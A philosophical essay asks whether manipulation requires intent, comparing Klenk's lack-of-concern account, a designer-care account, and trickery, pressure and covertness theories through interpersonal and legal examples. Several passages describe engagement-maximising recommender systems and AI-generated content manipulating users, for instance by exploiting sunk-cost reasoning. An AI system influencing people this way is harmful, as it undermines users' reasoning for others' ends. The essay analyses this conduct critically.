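# Manipulation Without Intent: Lack of Concern and Insufficient Care by Designers

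## What manipulation is, and why intent is in dispute

Manipulation is a way of influencing people. Common examples are guilt trips, flattery, nagging, emotional blackmail, and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the gaslighter's). Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. Until recently they seldom studied it for its own sake. It came up mostly in medical ethics and other fields where consent matters, because many people think a patient has not validly consented if her doctor manipulated her into agreeing. Arguments about nudges (small, non-coercive changes in how a choice is presented that steer people toward better options) brought manipulation more attention, and worries about online platforms have since added to it.

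Jongepier and Klenk observe in *Online manipulation* (2022) that writers almost always portray manipulation as requiring intention. Many also hold that a manipulator must intend to lead someone astray. Two proposals drop that further requirement. The lack-of-concern account, from Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, holds that influence is manipulative when the influencer chooses the means without concern for whether they show the other person any reasons. The designer-care account is about technology and takes up two sentences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, heavily revised in March 2026). It holds that a system can be manipulative without being designed to be, when and because its designer took too little care to prevent it.

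Both answer the question of which influences are manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the identification question. The evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. People easily confuse the two because "manipulative" is nearly always a criticism. But an interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's emotions to find out where she has hidden a bomb seems both manipulative and justified. Partly for this reason, few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence. Jongepier and Klenk, drawing on Allen Wood, add that "they are manipulative" seems an informative answer to the question of what is wrong with social media. It would explain much less if "manipulative" already meant "wrong".

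An answer to the identification question still limits what one can say about evaluation. If every influence other than persuasion and coercion is manipulation, and manipulation is wrong whatever the stakes, then only rational persuasion and perhaps coercion are ever legitimate. Keeping the two questions separate also matters for intent, because an influence might be manipulative even if nobody deserves blame for it. "They didn't mean to" may therefore excuse the manipulation rather than show that none took place.

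### Persuasion, coercion and what lies between

In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagined a physician whose patient needs a drug. She can convince him that the drug is necessary or coerce him into taking it. She can also make it clear that she will be upset if he refuses, and the patient, intimidated but not convinced, takes it to stay on good terms with her. Resisting would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King classed such cases, which fall between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

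It is harder to say what separates persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* ties the difference to reasons. A persuader wants the other person to appreciate the reasons for changing and to change because of them. A coercer also depends on reasons, since a credible threat gives its victim a very good reason to comply. A manipulator will use reasons when they happen to work, but can do without them.

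A definition of manipulation has to say more than that it is influence other than rational persuasion or coercion. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to make an impression that their clothes that day do little to support. This is hardly rational persuasion and certainly not coercion, but it would be odd to call it manipulation. Most attempts to say what else manipulation involves fall into three groups.

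### Three families of definition

One family of definitions holds that manipulation influences a target by bypassing their reason. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation might say that it has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, because some evidence suggests that the first wording leads more patients to agree. The two figures give the same information, so if the wording changes the patient's decision, it does so without giving them anything new to think about.

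The most influential version of this idea is the covertness thesis, the view that manipulation is always hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) apply it to information technology in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define online manipulation as using such technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them.

But much manipulation happens in plain view. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend together, he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, knowing that this will make her feel extremely guilty. It does, and she cancels. The guilt works even if Janice sees exactly what her father is doing. A broader definition, which counts any non-rational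 influence on deliberation as manipulation, would include Mike's behavior. Unfortunately, it would also include wearing a suit to an interview and showing people graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs.

The trickery account takes deception as its model. In an influential version from 1996, Robert Noggle held that to manipulate is to try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A liar does this with beliefs, and someone who makes a friend disproportionately afraid of a small risk to get her to drop a plan does it with an emotion. Defenders of the account disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle and Claudia Mills think the manipulator has to regard the belief, emotion or reason as bad, while Jason Hanna thinks it has to be bad in fact.

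The model case for pressure accounts of manipulation is something like a teenager who nags for a new phone until a parent gives in. This kind of manipulation works by attaching a penalty to refusal, such as more nagging, a sulk or the loss of a friendship. The pressure becomes coercion when the penalty is so severe that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to hold out. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation takes this form.

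Trickery and pressure are hard to unite because only trickery requires the person to be mistaken about something. The parent correctly understands that the teenager wants a phone, that the nagging will go on, and that buying the phone will stop it. In a nastier example from Klenk, a husband who cooks horribly tells his wife that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the food. A defender of the trickery account could look for some misplaced emotion that the husband hopes to produce, but it isn't obvious that there has to be one, since he only needs her to eat.

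One solution is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers the cases but doesn't explain why they belong together. Noggle's more recent theory is that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure produces an akratic choice (one made against one's own better judgement). But people who give in to pressure may not be choosing akratically. The parent who buys the phone, for example, may well judge that a quiet house is worth the price. Others, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, have concluded that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture everything called manipulation.

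If no feature of the methods connects a guilt trip with a lie, perhaps the people who use them share a characteristic attitude. Marcia Baron has suggested a vice, a readiness to go too far in steering other people, and Klenk's lack of concern is a similar proposal. Any such view has to specify what must be present in, or missing from, the manipulator's mind, so the search for a definition leads to the dispute about intent.

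### Three things that "intent" can mean

Mike's guilt trip helps distinguish three things that we often confuse when we use the word "intent". Mike certainly aims to influence Janice, since he says what he says to keep her at home.

A manipulator may also aim to influence someone defectively, by leading her astray or getting her to act on a bad basis. This is manipulative intent, and Mike may not have it. In Barnhill's example, he thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents so much, so he sees nothing faulty in the guilt he produces.

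Whether manipulators are aware of what they are doing is a further question. Mike knows what his remarks do to Janice, but another father could make the same remarks every weekend, with the same effect, and never admit even to himself that he was trying to keep his daughter at home.

This makes Mike a problem for Noggle's 1996 version of the trickery account. On that version, Mike is not manipulating Janice if he isn't trying to make her feel anything he regards as inappropriate, and this seems wrong. Hanna's objective standard helps if Janice's guilt really is excessive. But the fault then lies in the guilt itself, and Mike no longer has to intend that fault.

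Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements that an account of manipulation might impose. The general requirement is that manipulators be agents who can form intentions and act on them. The specific requirement is that the intention have a particular content, such as getting the target to violate a norm for belief or emotion. In his own paper, Klenk objects that the trickery account doesn't settle whether the manipulator must aim at a faulty state of mind or only at some particular state of mind, or whether anyone can pursue such an aim without being conscious of it.

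"Manipulation without intent" can therefore be any of three claims, and they differ a lot in strength.

- Someone can manipulate without being aware of what she is aiming at, which is roughly what Kate Manne argues.
- Someone can manipulate without manipulative intent, because she wants a result and does not much mind how she gets it; Baron's view, on which recklessness about the means is enough, belongs here.
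- Manipulation can occur although nobody is aiming to influence anyone at all.

The lack-of-concern and designer-care accounts mostly drop the requirement of an intent to manipulate, while keeping the aim to influence. On Klenk's 2021 definition, the manipulator aims for the target to do, think or feel something but has no regard for whether his method reveals reasons, and he may not be conscious of this. Similarly, in the typical designer-care case, the designer wants users to buy more or stay longer but never meant to achieve this by manipulative means. Klenk has since relaxed the aim to influence as well. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post, he requires only that the influence be non-accidental, and he thinks the influence of YouTube's recommender system meets this requirement because the system maximises engagement.

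Definitions in current AI research differ on what a manipulator must intend. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" their capacity to reason. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often use the word for influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. This definition includes an aim to influence but doesn't mention an intent to damage anyone's reasoning. The report also warns that AI-generated content may have unintended manipulative effects, which the first definition would not count as manipulation if "deliberately" is read strictly.

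### An algorithm that keeps whatever works

Software has made the dispute pressing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts on a digital platform and keeps the ones that increase a targeted behaviour, such as buying a product, voting for a candidate or staying on the platform. The algorithm could quite plausibly settle on features that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a possible example. A recommender system that maximises engagement might do best by drawing people into a long video series, because viewers who have already spent hours on it will carry on to avoid wasting those hours, whether or not they are interested.

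In a case like this, the company aims to influence people, since it wants them to keep watching. But nobody at the company need have wanted viewers to reason badly about time they had already spent, or have known that the system benefited when they did. The algorithm made the selections without evaluating whether viewers had a good reason to watch another episode. If manipulation requires manipulative intent, nobody has manipulated these viewers, although they are in the same position as viewers whom a cynical designer hooked on purpose. That similarity doesn't settle whether they were manipulated, since a person who slips on ice may be as badly bruised as someone who was pushed. Much depends on whether manipulation is defined by its effect on a person, like bruising, or by what someone does to that person, like pushing.

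The 2026 revision of the encyclopedia entry sets out five possible answers, and predicts that many readers will find the first two unappealing:

1. Manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind, so the lack of one does not stop the algorithm from manipulating.
2. Manipulation does require intent, so whatever the algorithm does to its users is not manipulation.
3. Manipulation proper requires intent, but technology can manipulate in a looser sense, or exert an influence that is merely like manipulation.
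4. Manipulation is a matter of lacking concern for how one's influence operates, so the algorithm genuinely manipulates to the extent that its workings display no such concern, which is Klenk's answer.
5. The algorithm is manipulative, even if nobody meant it to be, when and because its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing users manipulatively.

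## People who manipulate without meaning to

Philosophers questioned whether manipulation by people requires intent before they raised the question about algorithms. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, wrote that the dominant view, if there was one, was that manipulating someone requires intentionally bypassing or subverting their rational capacities. Marcia Baron and Kate Manne, in separate chapters of a collection on manipulation published the same year, both argued that requirements of this kind are too strong.

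Baron called her chapter "The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation". Mens rea, or "guilty mind", is the legal term for the mental state that a crime requires. Criminal law has a scale of such states, which helps show how much the philosophers disagree.

### Four levels of fault

Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, distinguishes four kinds of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Suppose a man who is slightly behind with his rent wants his sister to lend him money. He tells her in a shaking voice that he could lose his flat, and she becomes far more frightened than the facts warrant.

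- He acts with purpose if he wants her to panic, because people who panic lend money.
- He acts with knowledge if he doesn't need her to panic but is practically certain that she will.
- He is reckless if he realises that there is a substantial risk of this and goes ahead with no good reason for taking it.
- He is negligent if the risk never crosses his mind, although a reasonable person in his position would have noticed it.

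In all four versions, he intends to get the loan, but his attitude to her panic changes. Lawyers are used to separating the two, because a crime can require different mental states for different elements. For example, someone who purposely fires a gun to scare off a burglar may be only reckless about the neighbour behind the fence.

Almost all definitions of manipulation require the manipulator to aim to influence someone, but they differ on whether the manipulator must also intend or know about whatever is wrong with the influence. *Manipulative Actions*, the 1996 paper that set out Noggle's trickery account, requires the manipulator to intend the fault. Claudia Mills requires knowledge of it. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, her manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones, knowing that they are bad. Jason Hanna requires the manipulator to use non-rational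 means intentionally, but holds the manipulator to what lawyers would call strict liability for the defect, since the means need only make the target's deliberation worse in fact.

Baron holds that recklessness is enough for manipulation. Klenk's lack of concern is close to recklessness, though he has also called it negligence, and the designer-care account requires only negligence. Manne's view is harder to place because she asks whether a manipulator has to be conscious of her aim, and the Model Penal Code defines purpose as a *conscious* object. If someone is aware of neither her aim nor any risk, the Code would treat her as negligent at most, even if the aim explains everything she does.

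### Recklessness about the means

According to Baron, a manipulator may have only "a combination of intent and recklessness". He intends to get the other person to do what he wants, and he is reckless about how he does it. The brother in the third version is an example. He would be just as happy if his sister lent him the money after calmly looking at his bank statements, but he carries on with his performance even though he can see that it may frighten her far more than his situation warrants.

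A defender of Noggle could reply that this makes the influencer careless but not manipulative, just as someone who repeats a rumour without checking it is careless but not a liar. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, explains that the comparison with lying is one of the attractions of Noggle's 1996 account, because whether someone is lying or manipulating depends on what he believes.

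Since *Derry v Peek* (1889), English courts have counted a false statement as fraudulent if the speaker made it recklessly, not caring whether it was true. The directors in that case had told investors that their tramway company had the right to use steam power. They were wrong, but they honestly believed it, so the House of Lords found no fraud, however careless they had been. Fraud, which is closely related to lying, therefore includes recklessness and excludes negligence. This shows that stopping at recklessness, as Baron does, isn't arbitrary, though it doesn't prove that manipulation works the same way.

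Borrowing the legal term "recklessness" creates a difficulty, because under the Model Penal Code only taking an *unjustifiable* risk is reckless. Suppose the same is true of manipulation, and an interrogator will say anything to find a bomb and doesn't mind whether he terrifies his prisoner needlessly. He may not be reckless, because the bomb justifies the risk, and so he would not be manipulating her. Yet he seems to be a good example of someone who manipulates with justification. It is better to use "recklessness" to mean going ahead despite a risk one is aware of, and to consider whether the risk was justified when evaluating the manipulation.

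The other difficulty is that a reckless person has to notice the risk, whereas a manipulator, Baron adds, need not know that she has the intention in question. A person can notice the risk without recognizing the intention, as when a father knows that his remarks upset his daughter but tells himself that he is only being honest. Courts also commonly treat a drunk defendant as reckless about dangers he would have seen when sober, because he got himself drunk. Someone who takes care never to notice what her sulking does to other people might be responsible for her ignorance in a similar way. If a person neither notices the risk nor is responsible for failing to notice it, "negligent" is the more accurate word, and whether negligence deserves blame is a separate question.

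### Manipulativeness as a vice

In *Manipulativeness* (2003), Baron studied a character trait and treated it, as Aristotle would, as a vice at one end of a scale. The manipulative person steers others too much, while the person at the other end steers them too little, for example by keeping useful advice to himself or letting a drunk guest drive home. Such a trait could explain how people manipulate without meaning to, since people can act from habit without forming a plan each time.

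Defining manipulation as an excess of influence is too broad, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that coercion also fits this definition. So does continuing to offer good arguments to someone who has the right to decide for herself and has asked you to stop. That is annoying, but it doesn't seem manipulative.

This is less of a problem for Baron than for anyone who wants to turn her idea into a definition. She said her subject was the trait, not manipulation itself, and Jongepier and Klenk cite her for the view that manipulation is "too varied" to have core cases.

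*On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, an unsigned draft on Bowling Green State University's website, gives a more specific version of the idea. The draft is probably Manne's, since *Kate Manne CV* (Manne, 2026) lists a paper at a workshop at the university in March 2012. In this version, manipulative behaviour is wrongly trying to get people to think, feel or act in fairly specific ways, partly because one sees them as playthings.

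The requirement that the aim be specific comes from an example by Joel Rudinow. Someone sends travellers who want to get to Pinsk to Minsk instead. If he only wanted to cause them trouble, he has misled them, but we are less inclined to say that he manipulated them than if he had wanted them in Minsk specifically. The draft's formula probably excludes the tiresome arguer, who at least treats the other person as someone to argue with. It doesn't exclude a mugger, who has a very specific result in mind and may well see his victim as a plaything.

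### Joan's gifts

Manne's example is Joan, who gives many expensive presents to relatives she feels neglect her. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, it seems plausible both that her gifts are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty and that she doesn't consciously intend this. If both are true, manipulation doesn't require a conscious intention.

Whether manipulation requires an intention depends on whether Joan has no aim or fails to recognise the one she has. The second is much more likely. An aunt might be equally lavish with everyone, including the relatives who come to lunch every Sunday. A neglectful nephew who feels terrible whenever her parcel arrives feels just what Joan's relatives feel, but hardly anybody would call the aunt manipulative. Joan's gifts, unlike the aunt's, go to the people whose guilt might benefit her. She would also presumably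 be annoyed if they thanked her cheerfully and still never rang. Without these signs of an aim, there would be little reason to call her manipulative.

Manne doesn't seem to want to drop the requirement that a manipulator have an aim. The title of her chapter, "Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive", implies that the manipulator has a motive, even if it is opaque. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* states that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, but that people can act intentionally without being entirely deliberate about it or transparent to themselves.

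Even if Joan's aim were conscious, she would not necessarily count as manipulative on Noggle's 1996 account. Suppose a therapist helps her see exactly what she has been doing, and she carries on because she is convinced that her relatives *ought* to feel guilty. On that account she is not manipulating them, for the same reason that Mike, the father who thought his daughter's guilt was appropriate, was not manipulating her.

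The draft calls an attempt "manipulative behaviour" whether or not it succeeds, but says someone has been "manipulated" only if it does. If Joan's relatives don't feel guilty, she has behaved manipulatively without manipulating anyone. Calling Joan manipulative is therefore a judgement about her conduct and what lies behind it.

It is much harder to get from there to the claim that people can be victims of manipulation when nobody has behaved manipulatively. I can frighten you without trying to frighten anyone, but "cheat" doesn't work this way. Joan's case doesn't show whether "manipulate" is like "frighten" or like "cheat", because she does behave manipulatively.

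### Children and habitual manipulators

Small children sometimes behave in ways that look manipulative, although they are too young to form the complex intentions that some theories of manipulation require. A three-year-old who sulks until her father puts his phone away doesn't know that there are standards for emotions, so she cannot intend to make his fall short of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a theory implying that children cannot manipulate would be counterintuitive, even if their age makes them less blameworthy.

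Noggle accepted much of this conclusion in 1996. As Werner reports, he held that children who sulk for attention do not act manipulatively if they sincerely believe they are entitled to it, and he said the same about some adults. This seems a serious drawback of his view, since most parents can believe both that their daughter sincerely thinks she deserves their attention and that she is being manipulative.

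The evidence from people with personality disorders is less clear. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, describes manipulative behaviour as an integral part of how some of these patients deal with others, which suggests habit more than calculation. But he also observes that manipulation can be a normal response to being locked up and a quiet way of fighting back, which seems purposeful.

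According to *Mental manipulation*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, the psychologist Marsha Linehan thinks that much of what people call manipulative in borderline personality disorder is an unthinking expression of intense pain, and not deliberate enough to be truly manipulative. Linehan may well be right about her patients. But she assumes that manipulation has to be deliberate, so her argument can't help us decide whether it does. Clinicians who call these patients manipulative without asking what they intend assume the opposite, so their use of the word can't settle the question either. Children are better evidence, because there is less dispute about what they are doing.

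### Defending the intent requirement

The simplest defence is to deny that Joan is manipulative. The draft leaves some room for this, since it allows that an action can resemble manipulation without being manipulation. But a defender who says this about Joan must also say it about the sulking child and many ordinary guilt trips.

Werner describes a character, Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when their beliefs, desires and emotions best serve him. Egon lies to them and plays on their feelings, but on Noggle's 1996 account he can't manipulate anyone, because he never leads people away from what he considers ideal for them. A more realistic example is a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group to make her afraid, believing that fear is the proper state for someone like her.

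A defender could reply that Egon is a clinical case and not to blame for what he does. This reply helps only if manipulation is blameworthy by definition, which most philosophers who write about it deny.

But Egon and the principal both act with intent. They don't count as manipulators on Noggle's account because he judges whether an influence is faulty by the influencer's own ideals. He chose this standard partly because reasonable people disagree about when anger or shame is called for, and partly because an influencer who didn't know her target's ideals could never tell whether she was manipulating him. These are real difficulties, but one can reject Noggle's answer to them and still require intent. On a revised version, a manipulator must aim at a state of mind that is in fact faulty, whether or not she thinks it is and whether or not she is conscious of the aim. This version counts Egon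 and the principal as manipulators, and Joan too if her relatives' guilt is excessive.

The revised requirement is the most defensible one, and it leaves Baron's reckless manipulator as the main point of disagreement. The brother who wants a loan isn't trying to make his sister panic. A defender of the requirement can say he becomes manipulative only when he notices that the panic is working and begins to rely on it. That position is coherent, but it lets him avoid the charge by not paying attention to the panic's effect. If his sister found out, she probably wouldn't care much whether he had counted on her panic or had only been willing to cause it.

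Noggle's more recent theory, that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, doesn't obviously help either side. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the theory leaves open what the influencer has to intend. Someone can induce a mistake by mumbling, which presumably isn't manipulation, so the theory needs a further condition on the influencer's state of mind. Requiring recklessness would exclude the mumbler just as well as requiring purpose would.

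### Manipulating while trying not to

Manne goes further and says that people can behave manipulatively "despite consciously intending not to". For example, a mother might resolve not to make her son feel bad about spending Christmas elsewhere. When he rings to confirm, she could still make him feel guilty by telling him that she will be fine and has bought a very small chicken.

A conscious resolution doesn't remove every contrary wish, so what looks like manipulation with no aim may have one. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* points out that people accused of manipulation tend to deny being manipulative people, and that they often deceive themselves in doing so. The mother's behaviour would help to show what she wants. If she mentions the chicken only to the child who is staying away, and drops the subject as soon as he changes his plans, she probably wants him to come home. If she describes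 her shopping in the same mournful tone to everybody, whatever they do about it, she is just gloomy, even though her son feels guilty.

Baron and Manne give good reasons to think that a manipulator need not want to lead anyone astray or know what she is aiming at, but their cases don't show that she can have no aim at all. Although a newborn's crying gets exhausted parents out of bed by making them feel awful, few people would call this manipulation, presumably because the baby isn't trying to get them to do anything. Parents start to use the word a couple of years later, when the child has learned to cry to get a biscuit.

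## Klenk's definition: influence that disregards whether it reveals reasons

If people can manipulate without wanting to lead anyone astray, or even knowing what they are aiming at, it is hard to say what manipulators have in common. Klenk thinks they all lack a concern for showing people reasons. He has stated this idea in at least four ways since 2020, and the seemingly small differences between them change who counts as a manipulator.

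### The definition of 2020 and 2021

Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, a book chapter from 2020, set out two conditions that anyone who aims to manipulate must meet. In the article that followed in 2021, Klenk turned them into a full definition. M, the manipulator, aims to manipulate S, the target, if and only if:

- (a) M uses a method, m, with the aim of getting S to do, think or feel something, b; and
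- (b) M "disregards" whether m shows S any "eventually existing reasons" for b.

"Eventually existing" means that there may or may not be such reasons, like the German word *eventuell*. Condition (a) excludes accidental influence. Almost anything can be a method, including a gesture or a silence. The chapter takes an example from Barnhill of a house seller who bakes cookies before a viewing because the smell will put buyers in a better mood. The seller makes no claims, but she hasn't chosen the smell to show anyone a reason to buy the house.

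Condition (b) separates manipulators from persuaders. Klenk describes a typical manipulator as thinking, roughly, that she wants you to do b, so she will use m, and that she would have used m even if it hadn't shown you your reasons for doing b. She doesn't have to think this consciously.

The formal definition of 2020 covered only behaviour. The 2021 version added thoughts and feelings, and replaced "only if" with "if and only if". Under the earlier wording, anyone who manipulates must meet both conditions, but someone could meet both without manipulating. The 2020 chapter's main conclusion, that some software manipulates its users because it meets both conditions, depends on the stronger claim, so the 2021 wording made an existing assumption explicit. Klenk still wasn't entirely settled on it, since the 2021 article ends by leaving a full list of necessary and sufficient conditions to future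 work.

Both versions define what it is to *act* manipulatively. The chapter allows for manipulators so unskilled that they never get anybody to do anything, and the article leaves open what it takes for someone to have been manipulated.

In both texts Klenk called the manipulator's attitude carelessness, and in the chapter he warned that this doesn't mean sloppiness or negligence. He compared it to being carefree about one's reputation. Someone who doesn't try to influence what people think of him may still have an excellent reputation, and a manipulator may likewise reveal reasons without trying to.

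### What it is to reveal reasons

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk explains that a method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to do what she has reason to do because she recognises that reason. If a child eats his carrots because they were the first thing he saw, he has done what he had reason to do, but nobody has revealed the reason to him.

To avoid manipulating someone, an influencer only has to try to reveal reasons to them. Klenk gives the example of telling someone to stop smoking because all the experts agree that it causes cancer. The reason is second-hand, and the smoker may well ignore it, but the speaker means to convey a reason and so isn't manipulating him.

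Klenk holds that influence other than argument can also be innocent, because people respond to reasons through their feelings as well as by inference, and a picture or a display of emotion can help them do so. If a friend turns pale as you are about to eat a wild mushroom, you learn that it may be poisonous.

Klenk disagrees with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Klenk objects that we often have good reasons for unreflective thoughts, feelings and actions. Someone who screams at you to get out of the way of a bus leaves you no time to deliberate, but she isn't manipulating you.

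One of the chapter's examples shows that the notion of revealing reasons needs more work. Daniel, a young child, doesn't want to go to bed, and his mother promises him chocolate the next day if he goes now. Klenk counts this as manipulation because the mother doesn't intend the promise to reveal Daniel's reasons for going to bed. But to Daniel, chocolate is an excellent reason, and the promise makes him aware of it. Klenk's verdict is right only if revealing a reason requires that it already existed, as Daniel's need for sleep did. In that case, an employer who offers someone a wage would not be revealing a reason to take the job.

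The same problem affects threats. Klenk's manuscript distinguishes coercers from manipulators on the grounds that coercers rely on reasons, whereas the 2021 article allows coercion to be a form of manipulation. Which view is right depends partly on whether someone can reveal a reason they have just created.

The definition also mentions only reasons *for* what the influencer wants. A salesman might sincerely want you to appreciate a car's merits while saying nothing about its faulty brakes. He cares whether his method reveals reasons for buying the car, so he doesn't meet condition (b). In places Klenk also requires that the means help the target to "adequately assess her situation". This standard is probably better, since the salesman fails it.

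### Why the means and not the outcome

Klenk's manipulator doesn't care whether her *method* reveals reasons, though she may care a great deal whether the target has any. Parents usually know that their children have good reasons to go to bed, and people who design nudges often believe that everyone would be better off eating more vegetables. They count as manipulators because showing people these reasons plays no part in how they choose their methods.

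Klenk rejects an alternative definition, on which a manipulator doesn't care whether the change she wants is reasonable for the other person. Someone who cares about the outcome still seems manipulative if she will use any means to bring it about, while someone who cares about the means doesn't seem manipulative even if she is indifferent to the outcome. His example is a marketeer who puts up a poster listing the actual benefits of a new medicine. The marketeer need not care about the goals of everyone who walks past. Under the alternative definition, he would be a manipulator, and only altruists and people pursuing a shared benefit could influence anybody without manipulating them.

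### Against the covertness thesis

The 2021 article mainly attacks the covertness thesis, and its best example comes from Gorin. Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion. Wilson is a recovering alcoholic, and Adams tries to make her relapse so that she will lose. He drinks in front of her, keeps offering her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he doesn't hide why he is doing it. Wilson gives in at a difficult moment, her work suffers, and Adams gets the promotion.

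Adams hides nothing, so if the covertness thesis is right, he hasn't manipulated Wilson. A defender could say that he has only tempted her, which is still bad. But tempting someone can be a way of manipulating her, and Adams deliberately plays on Wilson's addiction, as a con man plays on greed.

In one of Klenk's online cases, Zaire, an online marketer and expert on behavioural targeting, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans to have children. She knows what the advertisers are doing and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts anyway. This case is less convincing than the Adams case, even by Klenk's own definition. Condition (a) requires the manipulator to aim at the effect, and the advertisers presumably aim to sell prams rather than to change Zaire's mind about motherhood.

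Klenk also argues from what the covertness thesis implies, because he doesn't want to rely entirely on reactions to examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, a target who discovers the influence has not been manipulated. Suppose a car salesman asks a customer to imagine what her colleagues will think of her in the more expensive model, and she realises that he is playing on her pride. According to the covertness thesis, this isn't manipulation, although it might have been if she had been too tired to notice.

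Klenk thinks this is a mistake, because whether the salesman manipulates should depend on what he does, not on how alert his customer is. He adds that if people could prevent manipulation by noticing it, they might seem to have a duty to notice it, and governments might prefer educating the public to restraining the companies responsible.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Whether I have deceived you also depends on you, because if you see through my lie, I have only tried to deceive you. Yet we don't conclude that people who fall for lies have failed in some duty. A defender of the covertness thesis can likewise say that the salesman tried to manipulate his customer and failed.

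Klenk considers a version of the thesis on which manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, and accepts that it would avoid the conceptual and moral problems. He replies that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject this version, and that it would weaken the case that more hidden influence online is a sign of more manipulation. Neither reply gives anyone else a reason to reject it. The example of Adams does, because he never attempts to hide anything, so it supports Klenk's case better than the general argument does.

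### Against the trickery account

Pressure is the familiar problem for the trickery account, on which manipulators try to produce faulty states of mind. Besides the husband who cooks horribly, Klenk describes Taylor, who can't afford much rent and moves into a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking but joins in because he feels he must to keep his place. As in the husband's case, nobody needs him to believe or feel anything inappropriate.

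Nudges raise a different problem. A school cafeteria manager knows that pupils take more of the food in certain places, so he puts the healthy food there. A defender of the trickery account could say that the manager is trying to make the pupils choose on bad grounds, since a salad's position is no reason to eat it. Klenk replies that the manager is only trying to get them to eat salad, and that if they do so on bad grounds, he accepts this as a side effect. This makes him much like Baron's reckless manipulator. But the food has to go somewhere, and anyone who doubts that the manager is manipulating the pupils at all will find the case unpersuasive.

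Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, similarly points out that fraudsters hardly ever deceive for the sake of deceiving. A fraudster who has an AI system write a distressing message wants the money and, in a sense, doesn't care about the deception itself. But he still intends to deceive, because his plan works only if his victim believes something false, and people intend the means they rely on as well as the ends they want. He therefore counts as a manipulator on trickery accounts.

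Klenk's manuscript also describes two politicians. One makes sexist comments to enrage the opposition. Their complaints annoy his supporters and undecided voters, which helps him. The other, whom Klenk adapts from Gorin, finds that her voters care deeply about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins, although she doesn't care about it herself. It is reasonable to be angry about sexist comments and to accept good arguments, so neither politician is trying to make anyone's state of mind faulty.

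A defender of the trickery account could look for some other norm that the second politician's voters break, such as a norm against acting on insincere appeals. Klenk answers that this is nearly circular, because manipulating people would then mean getting them to break a norm against being manipulated. It would be more natural to say that the politician breaks a norm by being insincere. But that places the fault in her rather than in what she does to her voters' minds, which is a large departure from the trickery account. Klenk thinks the departure is right, and that a single norm about how to influence people can explain the cases of pressure, nudges and the politicians.

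The vote-seeking politician is not a clear enough case to support this argument. If she does not intend to protect the environment, her voters will have a false belief about what she will do, and the trickery account can easily explain what is wrong. But if she will keep every promise because she wants to be re-elected, her voters have good reasons to vote for her, understand them and act on them. She may still seem to be using them, but it is no longer obvious that she is manipulating them. In 2024 Klenk himself claimed only "a lingering sense" that such a politician acts manipulatively.

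Klenk also doubts whether trickery is always manipulation. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, but everything that Bart is prepared to trust supports Donald Trump. Kelly therefore appeals to Bart's enthusiasm for donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party, and wins him over. Kelly believes that people should form beliefs only on the evidence available to them, so by his own standards he has given Bart a faulty belief. That makes him a manipulator under the trickery account, but Klenk is unsure whether he is one. If he isn't, Klenk's own account has the same problem, because Kelly didn't bring up donkeys to reveal reasons.

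### The parallel with bullshit

Klenk's account has a precedent in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt's liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to lead people away from it, while his bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, as long as it serves his purpose. The manipulator in the trickery account is like the liar, since she has some idea of how people ought to think and feel and tries to get them to do otherwise. Klenk's manipulator is like the bullshitter. Klenk describes his account as similar to a broader version of Frankfurt's, one that covers more than speech and is about reasons instead of truth.

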